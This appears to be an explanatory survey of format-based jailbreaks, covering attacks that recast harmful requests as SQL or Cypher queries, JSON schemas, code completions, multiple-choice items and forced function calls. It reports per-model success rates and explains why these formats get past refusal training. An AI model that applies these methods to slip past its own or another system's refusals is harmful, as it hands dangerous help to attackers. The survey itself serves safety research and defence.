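# Structured-query and format-based jailbreaks, and whether better instruction-following makes language models less safe

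## What is a structured-query or format-based jailbreak?

A structured-query jailbreak is a harmful request that someone writes as a database query, in the hope that a language model will answer it even though it would refuse the same request in ordinary language. It is one kind of format-based jailbreak, which relies on the form of the input or of the requested output, such as program code, a table, a multiple-choice question, or JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data). The request keeps its meaning in the new format. An engineer could understand the query at a glance, and the model evidently interprets it correctly too, since its answers are relevant.

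### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). That text includes a great deal of program code and data alongside ordinary prose, so the model learns those notations too. A model with only this training is not yet an assistant and may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

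Their remedy had three steps. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model further, using the second model's scores as a reward. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was a hundred times smaller. It followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. It also followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although the training examples contained very few of either.

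Developers teach refusal in much the same way, with examples of requests that the model should decline. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes models of GPT-4's generation as trained for language modelling, instruction-following and safety. The order has not changed much since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes pretraining and then a long "post-training" that turns the model into an assistant with particular values. Here, an aligned model is a language model that has gone through all of this training and is meant both to help and to refuse harmful requests.

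Refusal training does not remove a model's ability to do harmful tasks. For testing, Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model with reduced harmlessness training. That version reached a median score of 29.5 out of 32 at running a simulated voter-suppression campaign, a task that the fully trained model refused. An attacker who gets past the refusal could therefore use that ability.

The refusals work well against plain requests. When Anthropic put openly harmful requests to Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on Claude.ai. Over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, was rare, at 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

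A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. In Wei and colleagues' more formal description, the attacker starts with a prompt P that the model would refuse, then submits an altered prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. In their set-up, the attacker can only type into the chat and has no access to the model's internals or system prompt. An attack that gets past the model may still be caught by the product's other safeguards. OpenAI, for example, treats trained refusals as one layer, alongside classifiers that monitor traffic and investigators who look for abuse afterwards.

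### One request in several forms

Take a harmless request: list soups that cook in under 20 minutes. SQL, short for Structured Query Language, is a standard language for getting records out of databases, and in SQL the request looks like this:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM soups
WHERE cooking_minutes < 20;
```

SELECT introduces the field, the piece of information wanted. FROM gives the source, here a table of soups, and WHERE gives the condition a soup must meet. QueryAttack, the attack introduced in *Making Them a Malicious Database* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), divides a request in the same way, into content, source and condition.

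No database stands behind the exchange. The model has no table called "soups". It treats the query as a request and writes down some soups from what it learned in pretraining, much as a cook could answer the query on paper. Two more conditions make the request narrower:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM soups
WHERE cooking_minutes < 20
  AND vegetarian = TRUE
  AND servings >= 4;
```

Each condition is a constraint, meaning something the answer must satisfy. Constraints can also apply to the format of the answer, such as "at most five items" or "in alphabetical order". They can be written without SQL, so the sentence "list vegetarian soups for at least four people that cook in under 20 minutes" contains the same three conditions as the longer query. If an experiment tests an attack that both turns a sentence into a query and adds conditions, either change could explain a rise in harmful answers.

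JSON serves for records more than for questions. One soup might look like this:

```json
{"name": "tomato soup", "cooking_minutes": 15, "vegetarian": true, "servings": 4}
```

A schema is a formal description of the fields and values that structured data may contain. A schema for soups could require a name in text, a whole number of minutes below 20, and a true-or-false entry for "vegetarian". A schema can also convey a request. A user who gives a model this schema and asks for five entries that fit it will get five quick soups without having asked for soups in a sentence.

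*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) introduced a distinction between two ways of disguising a request. A content transformation changes the wording, encoding or framing but leaves the request in natural language, such as by translating the soup request into Welsh or having a ship's cook make it. A structure transformation keeps the request's meaning but rewrites it in another syntax, such as a query or a schema. An attack that combines both is called a layered attack.

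The boundary between content transformations and structured formats is less clear than the definitions suggest. Yoosuf and colleagues count Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, as a content transformation, although the result looks less like English than a SQL query does. They apparently do so because decoding it gives back the same sentence, with the same grammar. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) had drawn a similar line a year earlier in *CodeAttack*, arguing that enciphered requests stay within a "text environment" and may be closer to ordinary language for a model than they look to a person. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, instead sort jailbreaks by mechanism into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, with no separate family for structured formats. They put disguised wording under obfuscation, and requests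 recast as mathematics or coding tasks under "cognitive overload".

### Where the structure enters

For understanding the experiments, it helps to ask where in the exchange the structure sits. There are three possible places.

The structure can be in the wording of the request, as in the soup query. The user asks for the same thing as before, and the model can still reply in any form, including a refusal in plain English.

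A user can change the form of the task by giving the model a half-written program whose missing lines are a list of soups, a table with empty cells, or a set of options to choose from. The words "quick vegetarian soups" may still appear in ordinary English inside the program, but the model now has to complete something, and a refusal would leave it incomplete.

Software outside the model can also enforce the format. Many programs that call a language model need a reply they can process automatically, so developers use constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break a given grammar or schema. If the schema requires a number after "cooking_minutes", the model cannot write "I'm sorry" there, whatever probability it gave those words. A model given a query or a half-written program can always refuse, and the puzzle is why it fails to, but under constrained decoding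 the grammar or schema may not allow any refusal.

### How researchers count successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a response judged harmful within a stated number of attempts. A language model, called a judge model, normally labels the responses as harmful or not, since few teams could read thousands of them by hand. The number of attempts and the criteria for judging vary between papers, so the same ASR can mean rather different things. Yoosuf and colleagues allow up to ten attempts per request and count the attack as successful if any one of them works. Their judge model checks whether a response is harmful and whether it is relevant to the original request. Zou and colleagues have GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 and count only the 5s as successes.

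The refusal rate is the share of attack prompts that the model explicitly declines. The refusal rate and the ASR need not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still give nothing harmful if it misread the disguised request or answered off topic. Wei and colleagues label such outcomes "unclear". The two rates may also count different things. In *StructTransform*, the ASR counts requests and the refusal rate counts individual prompts, of which there are several per request. Yoosuf and colleagues ran 29 older jailbreaks against Meta's Llama 3.2 90B. The model declined 65.4% of the prompts, but the jailbreaks still obtained a harmful answer to 90.6% of the requests, because only one of the 29 had to succeed.

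The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, that gives 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. One paper could therefore report a 20% success rate and another 89% for the same attack on the same model.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the 20% arises because one request in five always gets through and the other four never do, trying each request ten times still leaves the success rate at 20%. In practice, repetition helps the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, as figures from Anthropic on a related attack show. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email, that a model will read while working for someone else. An automated attacker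 had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Fable 5.1, with an older model replacing it whenever a safety filter was triggered. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent and every scenario equally weak, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. It did so in 31 and failed all 200 tries in the other nine.

Instruction-following is the ability to do what a prompt asks and meet all its constraints. A model fails at this if it answers the longer soup query with four quick vegetarian soups and one chicken broth. Researchers measure it with tests such as IFEval and IFBench.

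### From ciphers to queries

Researchers have studied unusual formats as a way to get past refusals for about as long as they have studied jailbreaks. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues showed that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests in Base64, and they listed JSON among the output formats that safety training had probably not covered. A month later, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a method that held whole conversations in codes and ciphers. In February 2024, *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scrambled the request and put it inside a code-completion task that included the function for unscrambling it. The paper reported an average ASR of 77.5% over seven models and 86.6% on a version of GPT-4 from that time. CodeAttack followed in March and also used code completion, but without a cipher. In 2025, QueryAttack and StructTransform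 dropped most of these steps and put the request in a notation that any database programmer can read.

In CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues stored each of 520 harmful requests inside a program in three ways, as a single line of text, word by word in order, and word by word in reverse. With one attempt per request, the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight models was 51% for the single line, 68% for the words in order and 78% for the words in reverse, so it rose as the input looked less like prose. The paper also reports an ASR of more than 80% on every model, but that figure uses the best of the three formats for each model. The ASR for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 22% with the single line to 80% with the reversed words. For the smallest Llama 2 model, it fell from 88% with the words in order to 54% with the words reversed, because the model misread the reversed request and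 tended to take the first word for the whole task.

CipherChat showed a similar pattern on a larger scale. With its best English encoding, Yuan and colleagues obtained unsafe responses from GPT-3.5 in 23.7% of cases on average and from GPT-4, the stronger model, in 72.1%. They attributed the difference to GPT-4's "superior instruction understanding and adherence". But understanding and adherence are separate abilities, and some of the gap plainly comes from understanding alone, since a model can do little harm with a request it cannot read. In a sample of 50 conversations about crime in that encoding, GPT-3.5 gave a natural and relevant reply 48% of the time, while GPT-4 did so every time. Lv and colleagues give a similar explanation for their weaker results on Vicuna, an open model with poorer coding skills.

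Comprehension doesn't fully explain these jailbreaks either. Yuan and colleagues also tried a variant that pretended to use a cipher but encoded nothing. On requests about crime, it drew unsafe responses from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, slightly more than the real encoding did. GPT-4 seems to have followed the form of conversation set by the prompt and stopped refusing as a result. Developers have since worked hard to make models follow whatever format a user demands, because so much software now depends on it, which raises the question of whether this training makes models less safe.

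## How often do models answer harmful requests rewritten as queries?

In 2025, two research teams found that leading language models answered most harmful requests rewritten as queries. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to one of 159 plain requests, but to 141 of the same requests written in SQL. Success rates varied widely by model and format, and the same model gave harmful answers to 27 of the requests in JSON. Nearly all the models in this section date from 2024 or early 2025, and a few are older. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the figures may not hold for current models.

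### The same requests in SQL and JSON

Yoosuf and colleagues took their 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing models. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. HarmBench is meant to exclude requests with a legitimate use, so a model would be right to refuse all 159.

A second language model rewrote each request in the new format. Its output varied between runs, so the team could generate another version when one failed, up to ten per request. They tried each plain request only once.

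The table gives the ASR for each model and format, with the refusal rate in brackets.

| Model | Plain request | JSON | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% (99.4%) | 17.0% (81.0%) | 88.7% (7.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% (88.7%) | 62.3% (39.6%) | 96.2% (1.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% (92.5%) | 78.6% (19.4%) | 76.7% (6.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% (79.2%) | 83.7% (13.1%) | 86.8% (0%) |

(In their prose, Yoosuf and colleagues give 86.5% for JSON on the 3B model. The 83.7% here comes from their table of results.)

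A model's record on plain requests is a poor predictor of how it will handle a query. Claude was the hardest of the four models to attack in plain English and by far the hardest in JSON, but in SQL it did worse than the two Llama models on one comparison and about the same on the other. GPT-4o declined nearly nine in ten plain requests but gave harmful answers to 153 of the 159 requests in SQL.

To check the judge model, two people read 100 of the responses. The judge had labelled 62 of them harmful, while one reader counted 63 and the other 56. The judge and the readers agreed less closely on individual responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for one reader and 0.59 for the other, meaning the judge and each reader disagreed on roughly one response in five or six. The totals are still probably about right, because the errors went in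 both directions.

Some of the answers were good enough to be useful in practice. Yoosuf and colleagues used the JSON attack to make the smallest Llama model write 1,000 fraudulent text messages, then tested a classifier trained to detect such messages on them. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94 on real examples and 0.61 on the generated ones.

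### Allowing for the extra attempts

Comparing one plain attempt with up to ten SQL attempts favours the attack, but the published averages allow a rough estimate of the success rate per prompt. On Claude, successful SQL attacks needed 2.8 attempts on average. If the team stopped at the first success, the 141 successful requests took about 395 prompts, and the other 18 took ten each. About 25% of those 575 or so prompts drew a harmful answer. The same calculation gives about 2% for JSON, compared with 0.6% for the plain requests.

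A single SQL prompt worked much less often than 88.7% of the time, but still about forty times as often as a plain one. That ratio is very uncertain because only one plain prompt worked. The 25% figure is also probably too low for a first attempt, since the requests that were hardest to get answered each add ten failures to the total.

The refusal rates don't need this correction because they count prompts. Claude refused 99.4% of the plain prompts and 7.9% of the SQL ones. Refusals were only a small share of the cases where Claude failed to help with a SQL query. If about 25% of the SQL prompts got a harmful answer and 8% got a refusal, about two thirds got neither, presumably because the rewriting garbled the request or Claude misread it.

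The number of attempts alone can't explain the SQL result. The 29 older jailbreaks allowed nearly three times as many attempts per request as SQL, but got harmful answers from Claude for only 34.0% of requests. JSON, with the same ten attempts as SQL, managed half that. On Llama 3.2 90B, however, the older jailbreaks succeeded on 90.6% of requests, more than either SQL or JSON, although they took about twelve attempts per success and JSON took fewer than two.

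### Other formats on Claude

Yoosuf and colleagues then tried more formats on Claude, which they considered the best-aligned of the models they tested. They asked Claude to propose and rank 15 formats, then tested the top four, which were Cypher, YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers (Protobuf). Cypher is a query language for graph databases, which store records and the links between them. The other three, like JSON, are notations for storing and sending data.

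They also had models invent new notations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced Sylph, and GPT-4o produced Symlogix. A model can't have seen either in training, so every prompt included a definition of the notation for the model to learn from.

| Format | Kind | ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | query language | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Cypher | query language | 82.4% | 20.0% |
| Protobuf | data format | 27.7% | 57.2% |
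| Symlogix | invented | 23.3% | 72.0% |
| JSON | data format | 17.0% | 81.0% |
| XML | data format | 14.5% | 80.8% |
| YAML | data format | 12.6% | 56.7% |
| Sylph | invented | 9.4% | 83.8% |

The two query languages worked far more often than the other formats. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON did poorly because it already appeared in public collections of jailbreaks, so developers had probably trained their models on it. They conclude that safety training on one format doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that developers would have to cover each format separately. But XML, YAML and Protobuf did about as badly as JSON, and it seems unlikely that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful requests in Protobuf. Perhaps training on JSON did carry over to similar notations, but not as far as SQL.

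Another possible reason is that a query asks for something, whereas a schema describes a kind of record, and a model can respond to a description without supplying much. The YAML row fits this explanation. Claude declined only 56.7% of the YAML prompts, a much lower share than for JSON, yet fewer YAML requests ended in a harmful answer. Many of the replies must therefore have been neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

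The invented notations worked much better on Llama 3.2 90B, at 71.1% for Sylph and 85.5% for Symlogix. Both figures are from the results table, but the paper's text gives 80.5% for Symlogix. Since these notations can't have been in Llama's training data, this is good evidence that an attack need not use a format common in that data. The evidence on Claude is weaker than the paper's introduction implies. Yoosuf and colleagues cite success rates there of up to 97% against Claude for their further syntaxes, existing and invented together, but the 97% came from a layered attack using Cypher, an existing query language. No invented notation got above 62% on Claude, even with layering.

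### Layered attacks and o1

On Claude, layering a content transformation onto the data formats made up for most of their weakness. JSON rose from 17.0% to 93.7%, XML from 14.5% to 67.3% and Protobuf from 27.7% to 69.8%, but YAML reached only 39.0%. SQL, which had less room to improve, rose from 88.7% to 96.9%, and Claude declined none of the layered SQL prompts.

On Llama 3.2 90B, the content transformations succeeded at most 36% of the time when applied to ordinary sentences. JSON alone succeeded 78.6% of the time, and the layered JSON attack 94.3%, so the structure seems to have contributed more than the disguised wording did.

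Adding a layer sometimes made the attack less successful. On GPT-4o, the success rate for SQL fell from 96.2% to 90.6% with the extra layer. On Llama 3.2 90B, the rate for Sylph fell from 71.1% to 38.4%. Yoosuf and colleagues looked at the responses and found that Llama often couldn't understand the layered prompt. Each disguise makes a request harder to recognise as harmful but also harder to understand, so past some point another layer lowers the success rate.

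The team also built a benchmark of eight attacks, some layered and some not, and gave each attack one attempt per request, which avoids the problem of unequal attempts. The average success rate was 57.3% on Claude and 54.7% on Llama 3.2 90B. On each model, at least one of the eight attacks worked for every one of the 159 requests. Yoosuf and colleagues take this to mean that the attacks succeed on different requests. That may be partly true, but eight independent attempts with a 57% success rate would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time anyway, so we can't infer much from this result about which requests each attack works on.

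OpenAI's o1 was harder to jailbreak. It was an early reasoning model, meaning it worked through a request at some length before answering. Because o1 was expensive to run, the team tried four attacks in sequence, using each new one only on the requests that had failed so far. The layered Cypher attack, which had worked best on Claude, came first and got harmful answers to 46.5% of the requests. Adding SQL brought the total to 66%, JSON to 73% and an invented notation to 77.9%.

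The 77.9% for o1 isn't directly comparable to the 100% for Claude and Llama, because o1 faced four attacks and they faced eight. The gains had shrunk from about 20 percentage points to 5 by the time the team stopped, but more attempts would presumably have raised the figure somewhat. The 46.5% is more informative because it comes from a single attempt on all 159 requests, using an attack that had worked very well on Claude. Reasoning apparently helped, but o1 still answered nearly half of the requests.

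### QueryAttack: the model as a database

*QueryAttack* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a language model can serve as a database of general knowledge. Zou and colleagues released the work early in 2025 and published the final version at a computational linguistics conference that July. Like the SQL attack on Claude, their attack requests information in a notation that programmers use to look things up. It differs mainly in its range of notations, with nine styles: SQL, web addresses, and seven programming languages including Python, Java and C++.

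Each of these programming languages can express a question, although none was designed for that. A harmless request for a tomato soup recipe could become a few lines of Python that look up "tomato soup" in a cookbook and print the result. As with SQL, the model answers without running the code, and here it answers in ordinary English. Cipher attacks usually have the model reply in cipher too, which makes the task harder for the model and means the attacker must decode the answer.

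The prompt also contained plain-English guidance on how to read the query and how to reply, usually with examples. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the query and the guidance, and can't isolate the effect of the syntax.

The team tested 13 models, mostly on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the response got the top harm score, which is a stricter rule than many papers use. For six of the models, they compared the attack with older methods and reported both the attack success rate (ASR) of the style that worked best on that model and the ASR with no restriction on style.

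| Model | Best single style | Any style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 (November 2023) | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 73.6% |

The attacker has some advantage in both columns. The team could identify the best style only after trying them all, and being free to use any style is much like having several attempts. That freedom added 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 5 for Llama 3.3 70B, so on the 70B model the different styles must have succeeded and failed on largely the same requests.

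Comparisons with older attacks are less exact, because Zou and colleagues copied most of those figures from other papers, and the thresholds for success differed. Some gaps are too large for that to matter. CipherChat, which had drawn unsafe responses from GPT-4 in 72% of cases in 2023, scored 16% on GPT-4o and 3% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. CodeAttack scored 89% on GPT-4o and 2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The query attack scored above 85% on both. By late 2024, some models had become quite resistant to ciphers and to requests hidden in program variables, but not to requests that looked like database queries.

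QueryAttack's ASR on o1 was 50%, with any style allowed. To save money, the team used only 50 requests, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Yoosuf and colleagues' 46.5% falls within that range, although they used different requests and a layered attack. The two teams' results on GPT-4o were also close, at 96.2% for SQL with up to ten attempts and 96.4% for QueryAttack with any style allowed. The closeness is partly luck, but the teams used different requests and judge models, so the high rates are hard to attribute to a peculiarity of either set-up.

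### No format works best everywhere

The two studies agree less about SQL. Yoosuf and colleagues found that it was the most effective format against Claude and GPT-4o, and that models seldom refused it. Zou and colleagues compared nine styles on four models. The style made little difference to the average harm score on GPT-4-1106, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model. Llama 3.1 70B refused requests written as SQL or web addresses more often than those written in programming languages, which lowered their harm scores.

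Zou and colleagues think this may be because SQL and web addresses are closer to natural language. A short SQL query reads rather like an English sentence, such as "Select the recipe from the cookbook where the name is tomato soup." If the query asked for something harmful instead, a model could recognise it from the same words that reveal the harm in the plain request. The programming languages put more syntax between those words.

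But this is hard to reconcile with Yoosuf and colleagues' results on Llama 3.2 90B, a close relative of the same model. That model refused only 6.5% of their SQL prompts, against 19.4% of their JSON prompts. One likely reason is that the two teams wrote different kinds of SQL. Zou and colleagues filled three slots in a fixed pattern. Yoosuf and colleagues' queries could have up to eight columns, with joins between tables and conditions that were not in the original request. These queries look less like sentences, but they also add constraints, so more than the format changed. A model may refuse some kinds of SQL prompts and answer others.

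The rankings also shift from model to model within a single study. JSON worked slightly better than SQL on Llama 3.2 90B but far worse on Claude. A developer who tested a model with only one of these formats could badly misjudge how safe it was.

### An earlier attempt and a later one

Structured prompts had looked much less effective a year earlier. *StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 structures, including trees, flowcharts, tables, JSON and Python classes, on six models. Each prompt placed the request in one part of the structure and left other parts for the model to complete. A harmless version would be a flowchart labelled "tomato soup" with empty boxes for the ingredients and the method.

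Each model received 520 requests in each structure, for a total of 37,440 prompts, and the average attack success rate was 15.7%. GPT-3.5 accounted for most of the successes, with a rate of 67.1%. The other five models averaged about 6%, and Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to 0.38% of the prompts. On GPT-4, requests written as a Python class succeeded 28% of the time, while none of the other 11 structures reached 5%.

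Li and colleagues attribute the low rates to the request still being in plain words. When they disguised the wording as well, the best combination reached 94.6% on GPT-4o and above 80% on Claude 3 Opus. Adding a third layer lowered the best rate on all five models they tried it on, including from 95.6% to 17.9% on Claude 2.0. Their results suggest that merely putting a structure around a harmful sentence does little. SQL and Cypher may have done better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the rewriting split the sentence across different fields, but the models and requests differ too much between the studies to be sure.

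*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026), the most recent of these papers, reports some of the highest rates. Its attack recasts each request as a mathematical problem and puts it inside an unfinished program. The researchers tried each of AdvBench's 520 requests only once, so repeated attempts can't have inflated the rates, and they counted only responses that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10. The ASR was between 81% and 98% on five GPT models and averaged 97.6% on five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, both from early 2025.

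Liang and colleagues also ran a control on 50 of the requests and six models, asking in plain English for the same breakdown into steps that the mathematical version asked for. This succeeded 17.3% of the time on average, compared with 44.7% for the mathematical version alone, 65.7% for the program alone, and 87.3% for the two together. Most experiments with structured formats compare a rewritten request with the bare original, which leaves open whether the format or some other change made the difference. Here the plain version already asked for the steps, so most of the remaining difference should be due to the format. Fifty requests is a small sample, but the gap is wide.

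GPT-3.5 was an exception, consistent with earlier work on ciphers. The mathematical version did slightly worse on it than plain English (74% against 76%) because the model tended to rearrange the terms of the equation instead of giving the steps.

### Are larger models easier to attack?

Several of these papers suggest that bigger or more capable models are more vulnerable because they understand unusual formats better. Yoosuf and colleagues make the firmest claim, that vulnerability increases with scale and capability. In their own tests of Llama 3.2, however, simple attacks succeeded less often on the larger model. SQL prompts succeeded on 86.8% of requests with the 3B model and 76.7% with the 90B model, and JSON prompts on 83.7% and 78.6%. Part of the SQL difference arose because the 90B model sometimes malfunctioned and returned only a long string of hyphens, which lowered its ASR without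 making it any better at recognising harm.

Their claim rests mainly on the layered attacks. Some of these had an ASR of zero on models built from Llama 3 8B because those models couldn't decode the disguised text. With a simpler encoding, at least one of the eight attacks worked on 90% or more of the requests for most of these models. An attacker could therefore get around the small models' inability to read the complicated attacks by simplifying the encoding.

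Zou and colleagues' figures for Llama models, with any style allowed, show no clear trend:

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 92.9% |

The ASR rises by 4 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Zou and colleagues suggest that larger models may be at higher risk because they understand the notation better. But the smallest model had the highest ASR. (The paper's text describes this 1B model as slightly less vulnerable than the larger ones, but its table shows the opposite.) Models of every size refused between 2% and 4% of the prompts. The newer Llama 3.3 70B had an ASR of 73.6%, 19 points lower than the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, so Meta's training probably mattered more than size.

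The largest Llama model in any of these papers was one of the most resistant to attack. EquaCode succeeded on only 17.9% of requests with Llama 3.1 405B, and the best of the 15 other attacks that Liang and colleagues listed for comparison reached 27.5%. On Llama 3.1 70B, EquaCode succeeded 70% of the time, though with a smaller set of requests and a different judge model. But on DeepSeek-R1, which is larger than any of the Llama models, it succeeded every time. Liang and colleagues argue that stronger mathematical and coding skills bring greater risk if safety training doesn't keep up. Their result for the 405B model suggests that it sometimes does. A model has to understand a query before it can give a harmful answer, and very small models sometimes can't. None of these experiments shows that size by itself makes a model easier to attack once it can understand the query.

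## What happens when the format is the task, or the software enforces it?

Models often give harmful answers when the form of a task leaves no natural place for a refusal. "I can't help with that" fits awkwardly into an empty record or a multiple-choice question, but the model can still write it. Software that enforces a format can make a refusal impossible to write, and a harmful answer is then much weaker evidence that the model was following instructions.

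### Filling in a schema

In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) asked models to predict the output of a short program. A harmless version would define a "Recipe" record with fields for ingredients and steps, have the program request a recipe for tomato soup, and ask what it would print. Nobody runs the program, so the model has to make up a recipe and put it in the fields to answer. The recipe then appears as part of a programming exercise.

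The requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard set covering ten kinds of harm. The researchers ran seven of their 13 models on their own machines and reached the other six through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use a model. They counted a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable help. If a model filled the record with something harmless, such as a cake recipe, they counted it as a refusal.

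The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average, about 98% on the local models and 78% on the API models. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas see the gap as a sign that providers' safeguards help somewhat. But much of the gap comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the attack succeeded 25% of the time. Without that model, the API average would be about 89%.

On three of the local models, the researchers removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. The full prompt succeeded 94% of the time. Without the schema, the rate fell to 35%, while removing either of the other two parts left it at 72% or more. In another test, they kept the schema but gave its fields neutral names such as "field_1", and the rate was 66%. With these names, the models often still filled in the record, but with harmless content. Having a record to fill in seems to get the models to respond, and the field names seem to influence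 what they write.

The schema also made the harm harder to recognise. In a separate test, three models acted as safety checkers, judging only whether a prompt was harmful. They flagged between 50% and 70% of the attack prompts, but between 87% and 100% when they first copied out all the readable text in the prompt. The checkers had no record to fill in, so pressure to complete the task can't explain their misses. Some of BreakFun's success on the other models probably also comes from failure to recognise the harm, which has little to do with obedience.

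### Choosing among harmful options

*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 harmful how-to questions, written in Chinese and translated into English. Each question came with four harmful answers and no way to decline. A harmless equivalent would ask which of four ingredients thickens a soup best, without offering "none of these". The team put every question to each model in seven formats. The first was an open question, and later ones asked the model to choose an answer, then to explain its choice, and finally to give a procedure as well.

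For most models, jailbreaks succeeded most often when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation. In Chinese, the success rate rose from 1.0% on open questions to 31.0% for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It rose from near zero to only 1.7% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Picking an option doesn't necessarily help an attacker, who wrote the options. Chen and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, counting only responses that gave workable steps or otherwise made the harm much easier to carry out. In Chinese, these averaged 4.7% of replies to open questions across all the models, and 53.4% when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation. In English, the figures were 5.0% and 51.7%. Many models therefore added harmful detail of their own.

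Two further tests help to explain the rise. In the first, the team kept the harmful questions but replaced the four answers with harmless ones. The stricter rate on four models fell from 27–71% to 2% or less, although the models still usually picked an answer. The multiple-choice format is therefore not enough to cause the rise by itself. The harmful options seem to give the model content to build on.

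In the second test, the team added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", to the English questions.

| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

All four models could have refused without the extra option, which only let them refuse within the task's format. Adding it nearly eliminated harmful answers from three of them. This is good evidence that those models often failed to refuse because the format didn't include a way to do so. Llama 3.1 8B chose the new option only 2% of the time, so this explanation doesn't apply to every model.

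When the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure, the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese fell from 78% to 6%, and many other models showed a smaller drop. Perhaps the demand made the harm more obvious.

The low rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not hold on a second set of questions, which language models had written in Chinese. On the questions written by GPT-5, Claude's highest rate in any format was 99.7% and GPT-5's was 82.7%. Chen and colleagues caution that these questions may be worded differently and may be closer to the boundary of what is harmful, in which case answering them would be a less serious failure.

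### Function calls

Function calling lets a model use other software. A developer describes a function, such as one that looks up the weather in a given city. The model writes the value the function needs, called an argument, which here might be "Paris". The developer's program then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, gave models a description of a function whose argument would have to contain the harmful text, then read the text from the argument the model wrote. The function never had to run. With up to five attempts at each of 50 requests, they succeeded on 86% to 100% of the requests, depending on which of six models of the time they tested.

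Developers can require a model to call a function or let it decide whether to. Wu and colleagues had forced the call, so they repeated the test on three models with the call optional. They also put the same text in an ordinary chat message.

| Model | Forced call | Optional call | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% |

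Most of the attack's success depended on forcing the call. But Claude and Gemini still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests when the call was optional, and to almost none in chat. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers had done less safety training for function calls than for conversation, which would explain the gap. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only five fewer requests with the optional call than in chat.

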